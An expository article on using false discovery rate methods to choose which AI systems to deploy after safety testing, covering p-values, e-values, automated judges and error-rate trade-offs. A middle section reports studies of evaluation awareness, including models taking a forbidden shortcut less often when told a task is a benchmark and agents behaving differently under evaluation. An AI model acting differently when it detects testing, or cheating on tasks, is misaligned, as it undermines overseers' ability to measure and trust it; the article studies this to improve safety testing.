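# Choosing which AI systems to deploy while limiting the share that fail a safety bar

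## The problem of picking safe systems from a screened pool

An organisation deploying AI often puts several systems through a safety test and selects some of them based on the results. Every test is finite, so the results only estimate how the systems will behave in use, and chance makes some unsafe systems look safe. Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine and genetics, where researchers test many effects at once and then concentrate on the ones that look promising. One solution was to control the false discovery rate, the average share of mistakes among the items selected. An organisation can choose a selection rule that keeps this rate at or below a stated level, say 10 percent, without knowing which selections are mistakes.

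A candidate system is an AI model, alone or with its settings and safeguards, that is being considered for deployment. The safety bar is the highest true failure rate the organisation would accept. The bar is meaningful only if the organisation specifies what counts as a failure and which uses it covers, since a chatbot that fails once in 200 medical questions may fail once in 10,000 requests for recipes. A system passes if the organisation selects it for deployment after screening. Its true failure rate remains unknown even after it passes.

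### Where such pools arise

The most familiar pool is the one inside an AI laboratory. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. The laboratory may be choosing among several versions of that model, or among many ways of running one version. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, address how to choose settings such as the decoding temperature (how random a language model's choice of words is) or the threshold of a safety filter. Developers normally try a range of settings and keep whichever scores best on a validation set. The best score may be due in large part to luck, and the role of luck grows with the number of settings tried. Farzaneh and Simeone propose that the developer first fix a tolerated level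 of risk, then test whether each setting's true risk exceeds it. They also want the guarantee to cover the whole selected set, because separate guarantees for each setting provide little assurance about the set.

A hospital group also has a pool when it invites a dozen vendors to bid and runs the same test on every product. So does a site or cloud service that hosts open models, when it decides which ones to serve. Neither built the systems it is judging, so each depends on what outsiders choose to submit.

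Regulators can face larger numbers. In China, providers file generative AI services with the authorities if the services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings, reports 133 new services for September and October 2026 and a total of 1,245 by the end of October. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model directly had completed a separate registration. The notice does not include the number of services that applied unsuccessfully, so the size of the original pool is unknown.

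### Twenty systems and one test

Suppose an organisation has twenty candidate systems and a safety bar of 1 percent. It gives each system 1,000 test prompts, which it draws independently from the intended uses, and counts the failures. For now, the results of different systems are independent of one another as well. From best to worst, the failure counts are:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22, 30

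The obvious rule is to pass every system with ten or fewer failures in 1,000 prompts, because a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent, the bar, produces ten on average. Thirteen of the twenty systems pass. But a system whose true rate is at or just above the bar passes about 58 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5 percent passes about 12 percent of the time.

A more careful organisation starts by presuming that the system fails the bar, which is the null hypothesis, and passes it only if the test results would be unlikely if that were true. For the system with four failures, the null hypothesis is that its true failure rate is above 1 percent and the low count was due to chance.

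The p-value measures how lucky a system that fails the bar would have to be to do this well on the test. If a system truly fails the bar, its p-value falls at or below any level t with probability at most t, so bad systems seldom get a small one. Four failures give a p-value of about 0.029, because a system right at the bar shows four or fewer in about 2.9 percent of such tests, and a worse system does so less often. Five failures give about 0.066. If the organisation uses the 0.05 threshold conventional in much scientific work, it will pass the eight systems with four or fewer failures.

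That rule is defensible for a single system, but it gives much weaker protection over a pool than it seems to. Suppose all twenty systems were very slightly above the bar, so that none deserved to pass. The rule would reject each one with probability 0.9713 and all twenty with probability 0.9713 to the twentieth power, or about 0.56, so the organisation would pass at least one with probability about 44 percent. This is the multiple comparisons problem, in which a small risk of error in each test becomes a large risk of at least one error across many tests.

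The problem can appear even when each individual test is sound. Kaur calculates that requiring 299 prompts without a failure keeps the chance of falsely certifying a system with a 1 percent harm rate below 5 percent. That is correct for one system, but if twenty such systems each took the test, at least one would pass about 64 percent of the time.

A false pick is a system that the organisation passed but that does not meet the bar. If the system with four failures has a true failure rate of 1.2 percent, passing it is a false pick, but the organisation cannot tell this from its test result. A stricter cutoff makes false picks rarer but also rejects more good systems. Power is the probability that a system that meets the bar will pass. With the cutoff at four failures, power is about 95 percent for a system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent. For a system at 0.5 percent, half the rate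 the bar permits, power is below 50 percent.

| Most failures allowed | Systems passed, of the twenty | Chance that one system at the bar passes | Chance that at least one of twenty at the bar passes | Power for a system at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.9% | 44% | 95% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.27% | 5% | 68% |

Lowering the cutoff from four failures to two makes it unlikely that even one chosen system falls short of the safety bar. However, the organisation loses three of its eight systems, and the lower cutoff would exclude about a third of all systems with a failure rate of 0.2 percent.

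A pool in which every system sits at the bar is an extreme case. In a mixed pool, the organisation will probably care more about how many of the passed systems are bad, which depends on the pool as much as on the test. If five of 100 candidate systems have a true failure rate of 0.2 percent and the other 95 sit just above the bar, a cutoff of four failures passes, on average, 4.7 of the good systems and 2.7 of the bad ones. More than a third of the deployed systems are then bad, although each bad system had less than a 3 percent chance of passing. With 95 good systems and five bad ones, the same cutoff passes about 90 good systems per round of screening and, on average, one bad system every seven rounds. A single p-value is the same in both pools because it limits only how often a bad system passes, so it doesn't measure the share of passed systems that are bad.

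### The origin of the false discovery rate

Classical methods for multiple comparisons limit the probability of making any false selection. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary and greatly reduces power. They proposed limiting the expected proportion of errors among the rejected null hypotheses, and gave a simple procedure that does so when the tests are independent. Benjamini (2010), in *Discovering the false discovery rate*, traces the idea to two earlier papers. In 1982, Schweder and Spjøtvoll suggested plotting ranked p-values and judging by eye how many null hypotheses were true. In 1989, Sorić warned that "a large part of statistical discoveries may be wrong", and Benjamini and Hochberg saw that the quantity behind this warning could be a target for error control. Their paper took five years and three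 journals to be accepted. One complaint was that nobody used such methods on 50 or 100 hypotheses at a time. The method spread quickly once geneticists began testing thousands at once.

Screening was one of the uses Benjamini and Hochberg intended from the start. Their example was a search through chemicals for potential drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. Screening AI systems is fairly similar if the systems that pass go on to further checks, such as a limited release. It is less similar if they are immediately deployed to everyone, because the false picks then reach users without further checks. An organisation that deploys systems this way has reason to choose a lower level or a stricter kind of error limit.

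Ernst Wit, in a comment printed with Benjamini's paper, pointed out that the rate describes how a procedure performs over many uses. An organisation that holds the rate at 10 percent and passes ten systems cannot conclude that one of them is bad, or even that one in ten is bad on average across the rounds in which it passes exactly ten.

### How organisations approve systems at present

No laboratory or authority appears to have set a limit on the false discovery rate when approving AI systems. This conclusion is tentative because a company's release policy, or guidance from an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration, could contain such a limit without attracting much notice.

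Researchers have used the idea on related problems. *SafeGround* (2026) applies it to models that locate items on a computer screen. It sets a threshold for accepting predictions so that, with high probability, the error rate among those accepted stays within a chosen limit. This method selects individual predictions from a model that is already in use. Farzaneh and Simeone come closer to the deployment decision, since one of the guarantees they offer developers limits the expected fraction of unreliable settings among those selected.

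Much current safety testing falls well short of either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to a pass–fail proportion. Benchmarks typically report that proportion without a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how much chance could have affected even a single system's score.

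China does set a numerical pass mark. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that supports the filing process and took effect in November 2025, requires that at least 90 percent of a service's sampled output be free of 31 listed types of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random for a manual check and at least 1,000 for an automated one, and the service must reach 90 percent on both. The mark applies to the sample, so it has the same weakness as the ten-failure rule above. If the questions behave like independent draws, a service whose true rate of risky answers is 11 percent will pass one 1,000-question check about 17 percent of the time. The pass rule for model output has no margin for this sampling error and does not adjust for the number of services under review.

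Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no major framework, including China's, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The 90 percent mark makes that claim too sweeping, but the mark applies to a sample, and they want a limit on the true failure rate. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of use, and that a statistical tool then compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar worked example, in which an AI system helps evaluate tenders. The AI–human reviews showed an inconsistency rate of 2.8 percent, below a preset threshold of 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

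Both proposals judge one system at a time. A regulator that issued a thousand valid certificates at 95 percent confidence would approve no more than about 5 percent of the bad applicants. But it would not know what share of its approved systems were bad, because that depends on how many bad systems applied.

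## What it means to fail the bar, and the evidence about one system

An organisation that wants to limit the share of approved systems that fail its safety bar must first measure the evidence about each system. Statisticians do this with p-values or a newer alternative, e-values. Both are calculated from a count of failures, so they can mislead if the count is wrong or the test differs from real use.

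### The hypothesis for each system

Let θⱼ be the true failure rate of system j, where j runs from 1 to 20 in the example. This is the probability that the system fails on one prompt drawn at random from the prompt population. The prompt population is the full range of requests the organisation expects, weighted by how often each occurs. A fixed scoring rule determines which responses count as failures. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on more than the model, since a stricter scorer or a more skilful attacker will find a higher rate in the same model.

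If τ is the safety bar, the null hypothesis for system j is:

Hⱼ: θⱼ ≥ τ

In the example, τ is 0.01. Passing system j means rejecting Hⱼ. The null hypothesis includes a system exactly at the bar, although such a system just meets it. This convention simplifies the mathematics, and no realistic test could distinguish 1 percent from 0.9999 percent.

The direction of the hypothesis matters more. If the organisation presumed that each system was safe until a test showed otherwise, it could approve almost everything by testing on ten prompts, because a test that short seldom reveals a problem. Hⱼ instead presumes that the system is unsafe, so ten prompts without a failure give a p-value of 0.90, which is too high for the system to pass.

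### The binomial p-value

If the n test prompts are independent draws from the population, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for a system with x failures is the probability that a system exactly at the bar would have x or fewer:

p(x) = Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n prompts fail. For a system with no failures, the sum has a single term, 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.00004. One failure adds a second term, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹, which brings the p-value to about 0.0005.

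This calculation uses a system exactly at the bar, but the null hypothesis also covers every worse system. The limit on how often a system at the bar gets a small p-value also holds for worse systems, because they have low failure counts less often. To see why, suppose each prompt comes with a random number between 0 and 1, and a system with failure rate θ fails whenever the number is below θ. Raising θ can then turn successes into failures but never failures into successes.

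Failures come in whole numbers, so the actual chance is usually below that limit. For example, the four-failure cutoff passes a system at the bar 2.9 percent of the time rather than 5 percent.

### The e-value

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from a system's test results, whose average is at most 1 if the system fails the bar. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the system meets the bar. If the system fails the bar, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the system meets it.

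To construct one, the organisation first chooses an alternative failure rate below the bar, such as 0.2 percent. For each prompt, it divides the probability of the observed result at 0.2 percent by its probability at 1 percent. A failure gives 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. A success gives 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. The e-value is the product of these ratios over all the prompts:

E(x) = 0.2ˣ × (0.998/0.99)ⁿ⁻ˣ

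A system with no failures in 1,000 prompts gets an e-value of about 3,129. Each failure multiplies the e-value by about 0.2, because it replaces a factor of 1.008 with a factor of 0.2.

| Failures in 1,000 prompts | Systems with that count | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00004 | 3,129 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0005 | 621 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0027 | 123 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.010 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.029 | 4.8 |
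| 5 | 1 | 0.066 | 0.96 |

The average is easiest to check one prompt at a time. A system with failure rate θ gets a factor of 0.2 with probability θ and a factor of 0.998/0.99 with probability 1 − θ. At θ = 0.01, the average factor is 0.002 + 0.998 = 1. At any higher θ, the smaller factor has more weight, so the average is below 1. Because the prompts are independent, the average e-value is the product of these averages, so it is also at most 1. For a system with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent, the average e-value over 1,000 prompts is about 0.017.

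An e-value also limits the probability of error. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 20 no more than 5 percent of the time. An organisation that wants a 5 percent limit for each system can therefore pass those with e-values of 20 or more. In the example, these are the systems with three or fewer failures, so seven pass, compared with eight when using p-values.

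The e-value is therefore weaker evidence when an organisation runs a single fixed test, but it has advantages in more complicated settings. Farzaneh and Simeone note that p-values are hard to combine and do not generally stay valid if the tester looks at the results to decide when to stop. E-values avoid both problems, so testers can update them during testing and use them in the e-BH rule, which selects among systems whose results are correlated.

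The alternative rate affects how useful an e-value is, but not whether it is valid. With an alternative rate of 0.5 percent, a system with no failures gets an e-value of 154 instead of 3,129, while a system with four failures gets 9.4 instead of 4.8. The organisation must choose the rate before it sees the results. If it chose whichever rate gave each system the highest e-value, the average e-value for a system at the bar would exceed 1 and the guarantee would no longer hold.

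### How many prompts rare failures require

A system with no failures on n prompts has a p-value of (1 − τ)ⁿ. Reducing this to 0.05 takes roughly 3/τ prompts, so a bar ten times stricter requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur reports these figures alongside a less demanding standard, the number of prompts without a failure that should halve the odds that a system has the stated harm rate rather than half that rate.

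| Harm rate to rule out | Clean prompts for p ≤ 0.05 | Clean prompts to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 |

If the organisation in the example lowered its bar to 0.1 percent, none of its twenty systems could pass, because even the one with no failures would have a p-value of 0.37. A stricter p-value threshold requires far fewer extra prompts than a stricter bar. At the 1 percent bar, reducing the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 less than doubles the number of prompts a system must complete without a failure, from 299 to 528.

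These are minimum sizes, and a test that small will reject many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent has only about a 55 percent chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure, but a 95 percent chance of passing the 1,000-prompt test, which allows up to four failures.

Kaur's July 2026 analysis compares these requirements with eight existing test suites. Seven have more than 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would be reasonable evidence against a 1 percent harm rate, if the prompts are independent and measure the harm in question. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to provide such evidence against a 0.1 percent rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would get a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, about 59 percent of the time. The analysis assumes harm rates rather than measuring them, and some of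 the suites test something else, such as whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Kaur also calculates when larger benchmarks stop being practical. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only for harm rates above about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. Some catastrophic harms may be rarer than that, though Kaur does not claim that any particular category is. For these harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

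Skilled attackers could provide some of this evidence. Suppose an expert team can get harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. In Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful output on a benchmark aimed at a 0.1 percent harm rate. The 90 and 10 percent figures are illustrative, and developers would have to measure the team's success on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. If the team adapts each attack to the previous response, the whole series counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

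### Prompts that resemble one another

The binomial calculation requires independent prompts, but test authors often write many variations on one template. A system that handles the first variation will probably handle the others, so each additional one provides less information.

In an extreme case, the 1,000 prompts might consist of 100 families of ten, and every system might either fail all ten prompts in a family or handle all ten. The test would then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent prompts. A system with no failures would have a p-value of 0.37 instead of 0.00004.

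Real families are less uniform. A standard approximation, which Kaur uses, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 groups of related questions and found that the true standard error of a model's score was about 1.4 to 2.1 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Those simulations concern average scores, so the ratios may not carry over to rare failures, but positive correlation within families always makes a bad system more likely to show no failures in the test.

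When testers sample several responses to each prompt, the failure rate depends on whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model, reported that four of 328 prompts produced at least one harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Without that number, readers can't estimate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

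### Failures counted by an automated judge

Testing twenty systems on 1,000 prompts produces 20,000 responses. Few organisations will pay people to read them all, so many use another language model as a judge. The judge misses some failures, which lowers its failure count, and flags some acceptable responses, which raises it.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to adjust for this. They use the judge's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable responses it flags by mistake. A system exactly at the bar will have flagged responses at this rate:

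τ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × τ

Suppose the judge has a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. A system at the 1 percent bar produces, on average, ten failures and 990 acceptable responses per 1,000 prompts. On average, the judge flags nine of the failures and 19.8 of the acceptable responses, or 28.8 in total. A 1 percent bar on the true failure rate therefore corresponds to a 2.88 percent bar on the share of responses the judge flags.

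An organisation that didn't account for the judge's false alarms would reject nearly every system, since even one that never failed would average 20 flags. Missed failures are more dangerous. If the judge caught only half of all failures and raised no false alarms, a system with a true failure rate of 2 percent would appear to fail 1 percent of the time, which would put it at the bar.

Converting the bar does not restore the information lost to the judge's mistakes. Even if the organisation knew both rates exactly, the method would allow at most 20 flags in 1,000 responses at the 5 percent level, so a system that never failed would pass only about 56 percent of the time.

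The organisation usually has to estimate the two rates as well, by comparing the judge with human reviewers on a smaller set of responses. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to account for this uncertainty. With a 5 percent limit on passing a bad system, the judge's flag rate must be below:

τ′ − 1.645 × √[τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − τ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge labels, n₁ is the number of failures in the human-labelled set, and n₀ is the number of acceptable responses in that set. The three terms under the square root reflect the uncertainty in the flag rate, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. A small human-labelled set makes the last two terms larger, which makes it harder for the system to pass.

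Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three public datasets. Two of these, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain toxic or offensive comments, and the systems under test were small language models that classified them. The third, SafeRLHF, concerns the safety of generated answers, and was used to test Alpaca-7B, an older chat model. The method kept false approvals near the intended 5 percent. It passed more good systems than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but not when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference, another way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones, usually passed more good systems than the method did. None of the practical methods matched an idealised test that was given the judge's error rates.

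The method may not suit rare failures. The main simulation used a bar of 25 percent, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. In the running example, 1,000 human-labelled responses from a system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would contain only about two failures, far too few to estimate the judge's true-positive rate. The paper's power formula implies that this system would pass roughly 40 percent of the time if the organisation added 10,000 judge labels, compared with 95 percent with human labels alone. The extra labels do not help because the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real failures.

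The guarantee is also weaker when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues call it a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem limits false approvals to the chosen level plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. With two known failures, that term may be large. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures and suggest exact confidence bounds as a future improvement.

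A judge's accuracy can vary across the prompt population too. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify refusals in several Indian languages and asked native speakers to check its labels. Agreement was at least 0.85 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation that estimated the judge's error rates in Hindi and applied them to Telugu would set the bar at the wrong level.

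### Different behaviour in testing and in use

Everything so far concerns sampling error, the difference between a system's test result and its true failure rate on the prompt population. A larger test reduces this error but does not help if the prompts come from the wrong population.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1 percent of English requests and 20 percent of requests in another language. If the test is entirely in English but a tenth of real users write in the other language, the system's failure rate in use is about 2.1 percent. The system will usually pass a test with a 1 percent bar, and that result is correct for English requests. Adding more English prompts would make the estimate of the English failure rate more precise, but that rate would still not describe the organisation's users.

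Kaur argues mathematically that, without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. This is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate attacks and the queries came from ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

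Even a representative set of prompts can give misleading results if the system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Garg and colleagues gave four open models the same requests with and without a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9 points. The models also refused more often when told only that a safety team would review the responses than when told about logging for service quality. These models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

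*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two newer Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that an organisation cannot assume a new version will respond to testing as the old one did.

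Agents can also do worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this gap in all six OpenAI models it studied, based on how they responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A gap like this would cause an organisation to reject good systems rather than pass bad ones.

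No multiple-testing rule can correct for these differences. If a system fails on 0.3 percent of test prompts and 3 percent of real requests, it passes the four-failure cutoff about 82 percent of the time. It would pass a test ten times as long, with the cutoff adjusted to match, almost every time. If every system in the pool behaved this way, the organisation could hold its false discovery rate at 10 percent for the test population and still deploy only systems that fail the bar in use.

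The organisation can make an explicit assumption about the gap between failure rates in testing and in use. If it has good reason to believe that no system fails more than three times as often in use as in testing, it can test against a bar of one third of a percent instead of 1 percent. In the example, the system with no failures then has a p-value of about 0.035, and those with one failure have p-values of about 0.15. Only one of the twenty systems passes at the 0.05 threshold.

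The factor of three would have to come from observing systems in use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. An undeployed system has no such record, so the organisation would have to extrapolate from earlier systems.

Outside reviewers doubt how much current evaluations can establish. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models pursuing unintended aims was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not because of their training or safeguards. They called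 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. They judged an argument about catastrophic risk, not a failure rate measured against a numerical bar, so their review does not estimate how much stricter a test bar should be.

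## Which error to limit

Once the organisation has a p-value or e-value for each of the twenty systems, it must decide which error rate its selection rule should limit. Some error rates are much stricter than others, and the choice matters most when a single mistake could do serious harm.

### The error rates compared

Let R be the number of systems passed in one round of screening, and V the number of false picks among them. The organisation can observe R but not V. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives standard definitions of all the measures below except the positive false discovery rate.

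To see how these errors differ, suppose two organisations each screen twenty systems per round, ten of which meet the bar, and always pass ten. In every round, Organisation A passes exactly one system that falls below the bar. Organisation B passes none in nine rounds out of ten, but in the tenth, all ten systems it passes fall below the bar.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-system error rate | Probability that a particular bad system passes | 10% | 10% |
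| Family-wise error rate | Probability that V is at least 1 | 100% | 10% |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V/R in one round, or 0 if nothing passes | always 10% | 0% or 100% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Average FDP over all rounds | 10% | 10% |
| Positive false discovery rate | Average FDP over rounds in which something passes | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery exceedance, with a limit of 10% | Probability that the FDP is above 10% | 0% | 10% |

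Both have the same false discovery rate, although B occasionally deploys only bad systems. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the actual proportion of false discoveries may be far from its average, and correlated test results make this more likely.

The FDP is zero when there are no false picks and never exceeds 1, so the false discovery rate cannot exceed the family-wise error rate. A rule that limits the family-wise rate therefore also limits the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg pointed out that the two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, meaning no system in the pool meets the bar.

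The positive false discovery rate counts only rounds in which something passes. Suppose a rule passes something in one round out of five, and half of the systems it passes are bad. Its positive false discovery rate is 50 percent, but its false discovery rate is only 10 percent, because the four empty rounds count as zero. The positive false discovery rate is closer to what people usually mean by the share of bad approvals. But no rule that ever passes anything can guarantee a low positive false discovery rate, because the rate is always 100 percent in a pool with no safe systems.

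### Why a 5 percent test does not fix the share of bad approvals

Even when a test's error rate per system is fixed, the share of approved systems that are bad depends on how many applicants are safe. Suppose a regulator has 100 applicants and a test that passes 5 percent of bad systems and 80 percent of safe ones. If ten applicants are safe, the regulator approves an average of eight safe systems and 4.5 bad ones, so about 36 percent of approvals are bad. If 90 are safe, about 0.7 percent of approvals are bad.

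In general, if a fraction π of applicants are safe and bad systems pass with probability t, the bad share is:

(1 − π)t / [(1 − π)t + π × power]

| Safe applicants, of 100 | Safe systems approved | Bad systems approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 36 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 5.9% |
| 90 | 72 | 0.5 | 0.7% |

Making the test more powerful has a limited effect on the bad share. With ten safe applicants and 90 unsafe ones, a test that passed every safe system would still leave a bad share of 31 percent, because greater power doesn't reduce the number of unsafe systems approved.

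Each of these shares is one average divided by another, so it differs slightly from the false discovery rate, which is the average of the proportion itself. With ten safe applicants and independent results, the false discovery rate is about 35 percent rather than 36. The proportion varies widely between rounds, and in about 6 percent of them the regulator would approve more bad systems than safe ones.

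The same arithmetic has caused alarm about published science. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the probability that a finding is true depends on the study's power and bias and on the ratio of real to absent effects among those a field investigates. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, warned that if you claim a discovery at p = 0.05, "you will be wrong at least 30% of the time".

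Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected that this result depended on the assumption that only 10 percent of the effects tested were real. They called that figure "wholly unrealistic" but admitted that they did not know the true one. A regulator also does not know how many of its applicants are safe. It can avoid guessing by using a selection rule, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule, that takes all the results into account and becomes stricter when few systems do well.

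Such a rule needs a pool of applicants. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, regretted using the term "false discovery rate" because corrections for multiple comparisons leave a single p-value unchanged. If a regulator judges one applicant at a time, limiting the false discovery rate to 5 percent is the same as running an ordinary 5 percent test on each. Most of the systems it approves over the years could still fail the safety bar if most applicants do.

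### The case for accepting some false picks

The argument for limiting the false discovery rate, rather than trying to avoid every false pick, has four premises:

1. The organisation can tolerate some bad systems in return for more good ones.
2. The harms from different bad systems are comparable and add up, so it makes sense to count them.
3. Later safeguards catch many bad systems before they do much damage.
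4. Screening happens often enough for an average over rounds to matter.

If all four conditions hold, avoiding every false pick is wasteful. An organisation that can find and withdraw its occasional mistakes may reasonably choose a looser cutoff to keep good systems that a stricter one would reject.

Whether errors are tolerable depends on what the systems do. If an organisation passes fifty systems and one of them will help a user build a biological weapon, the false discovery proportion is 2 percent, which is below a 10 percent level, but the other 49 systems do not make up for that one. The organisation can ask whether it would still deploy the whole set if it knew that one system was bad but not which. It probably would if the systems were recipe assistants that sometimes give poor advice, but it should not if they set insulin doses.

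Counting false picks also treats unequal harms as equal. A system that fails 1.1 percent of the time counts the same as one that fails 20 percent of the time, as does a system with a hundred users and one with a million. The overall proportion can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of system. If an organisation passes 45 recipe assistants that all meet the bar and five medical assistants that all fail it, 10 percent of its picks are false.

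A limit on the share of deployed systems that fail the safety bar allows more failures as more systems are deployed. At 10 percent, it allows one bad system among ten and twenty among 200. That is reasonable if the benefits grow at the same pace, but not if the bad systems all add to one total that society can bear only up to a point, such as the number of people able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

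Later safeguards can reduce the problem. If one in ten passed systems is bad, and a limited release exposes nine out of ten bad systems, only about 1 percent of those that remain will be bad. This calculation assumes that the release catches failures the original test missed. If both use similar prompts, or if a system behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, the bad systems that passed the test are also the most likely to get through the release. Safeguards also do little once the harm is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and cannot recall the copies.

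The fourth premise fails for a hospital that chooses its systems once and keeps them for years. A 10 percent false discovery rate allows a 10 percent chance that everything it buys is bad, and no later rounds will balance that out. Averaging across many hospitals may satisfy a health ministry, but it does little for patients at a hospital that bought bad systems. If results are independent, the proportion of bad systems in a very large pool will usually be close to its average, but an organisation that passes only eight systems can only have a proportion of 0, 12.5 percent, 25 percent and so on.

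If a pool contains no safe system, every pick is a false pick, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of passing at least one system. A 10 percent limit protects the organisation because it deploys nothing in at least nine rounds out of ten. But if it kept screening pools like this, it could deploy bad systems in up to one round in ten and stay within the limit, even though every system it had deployed was bad.

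### Stricter limits for severe harms

When even one false pick would be unacceptable, the organisation can limit the family-wise error rate instead. The simplest method, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of systems. With twenty systems and a 5 percent limit, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025 to pass. Three pass, and the two systems with two failures narrowly miss, with p-values of 0.0027.

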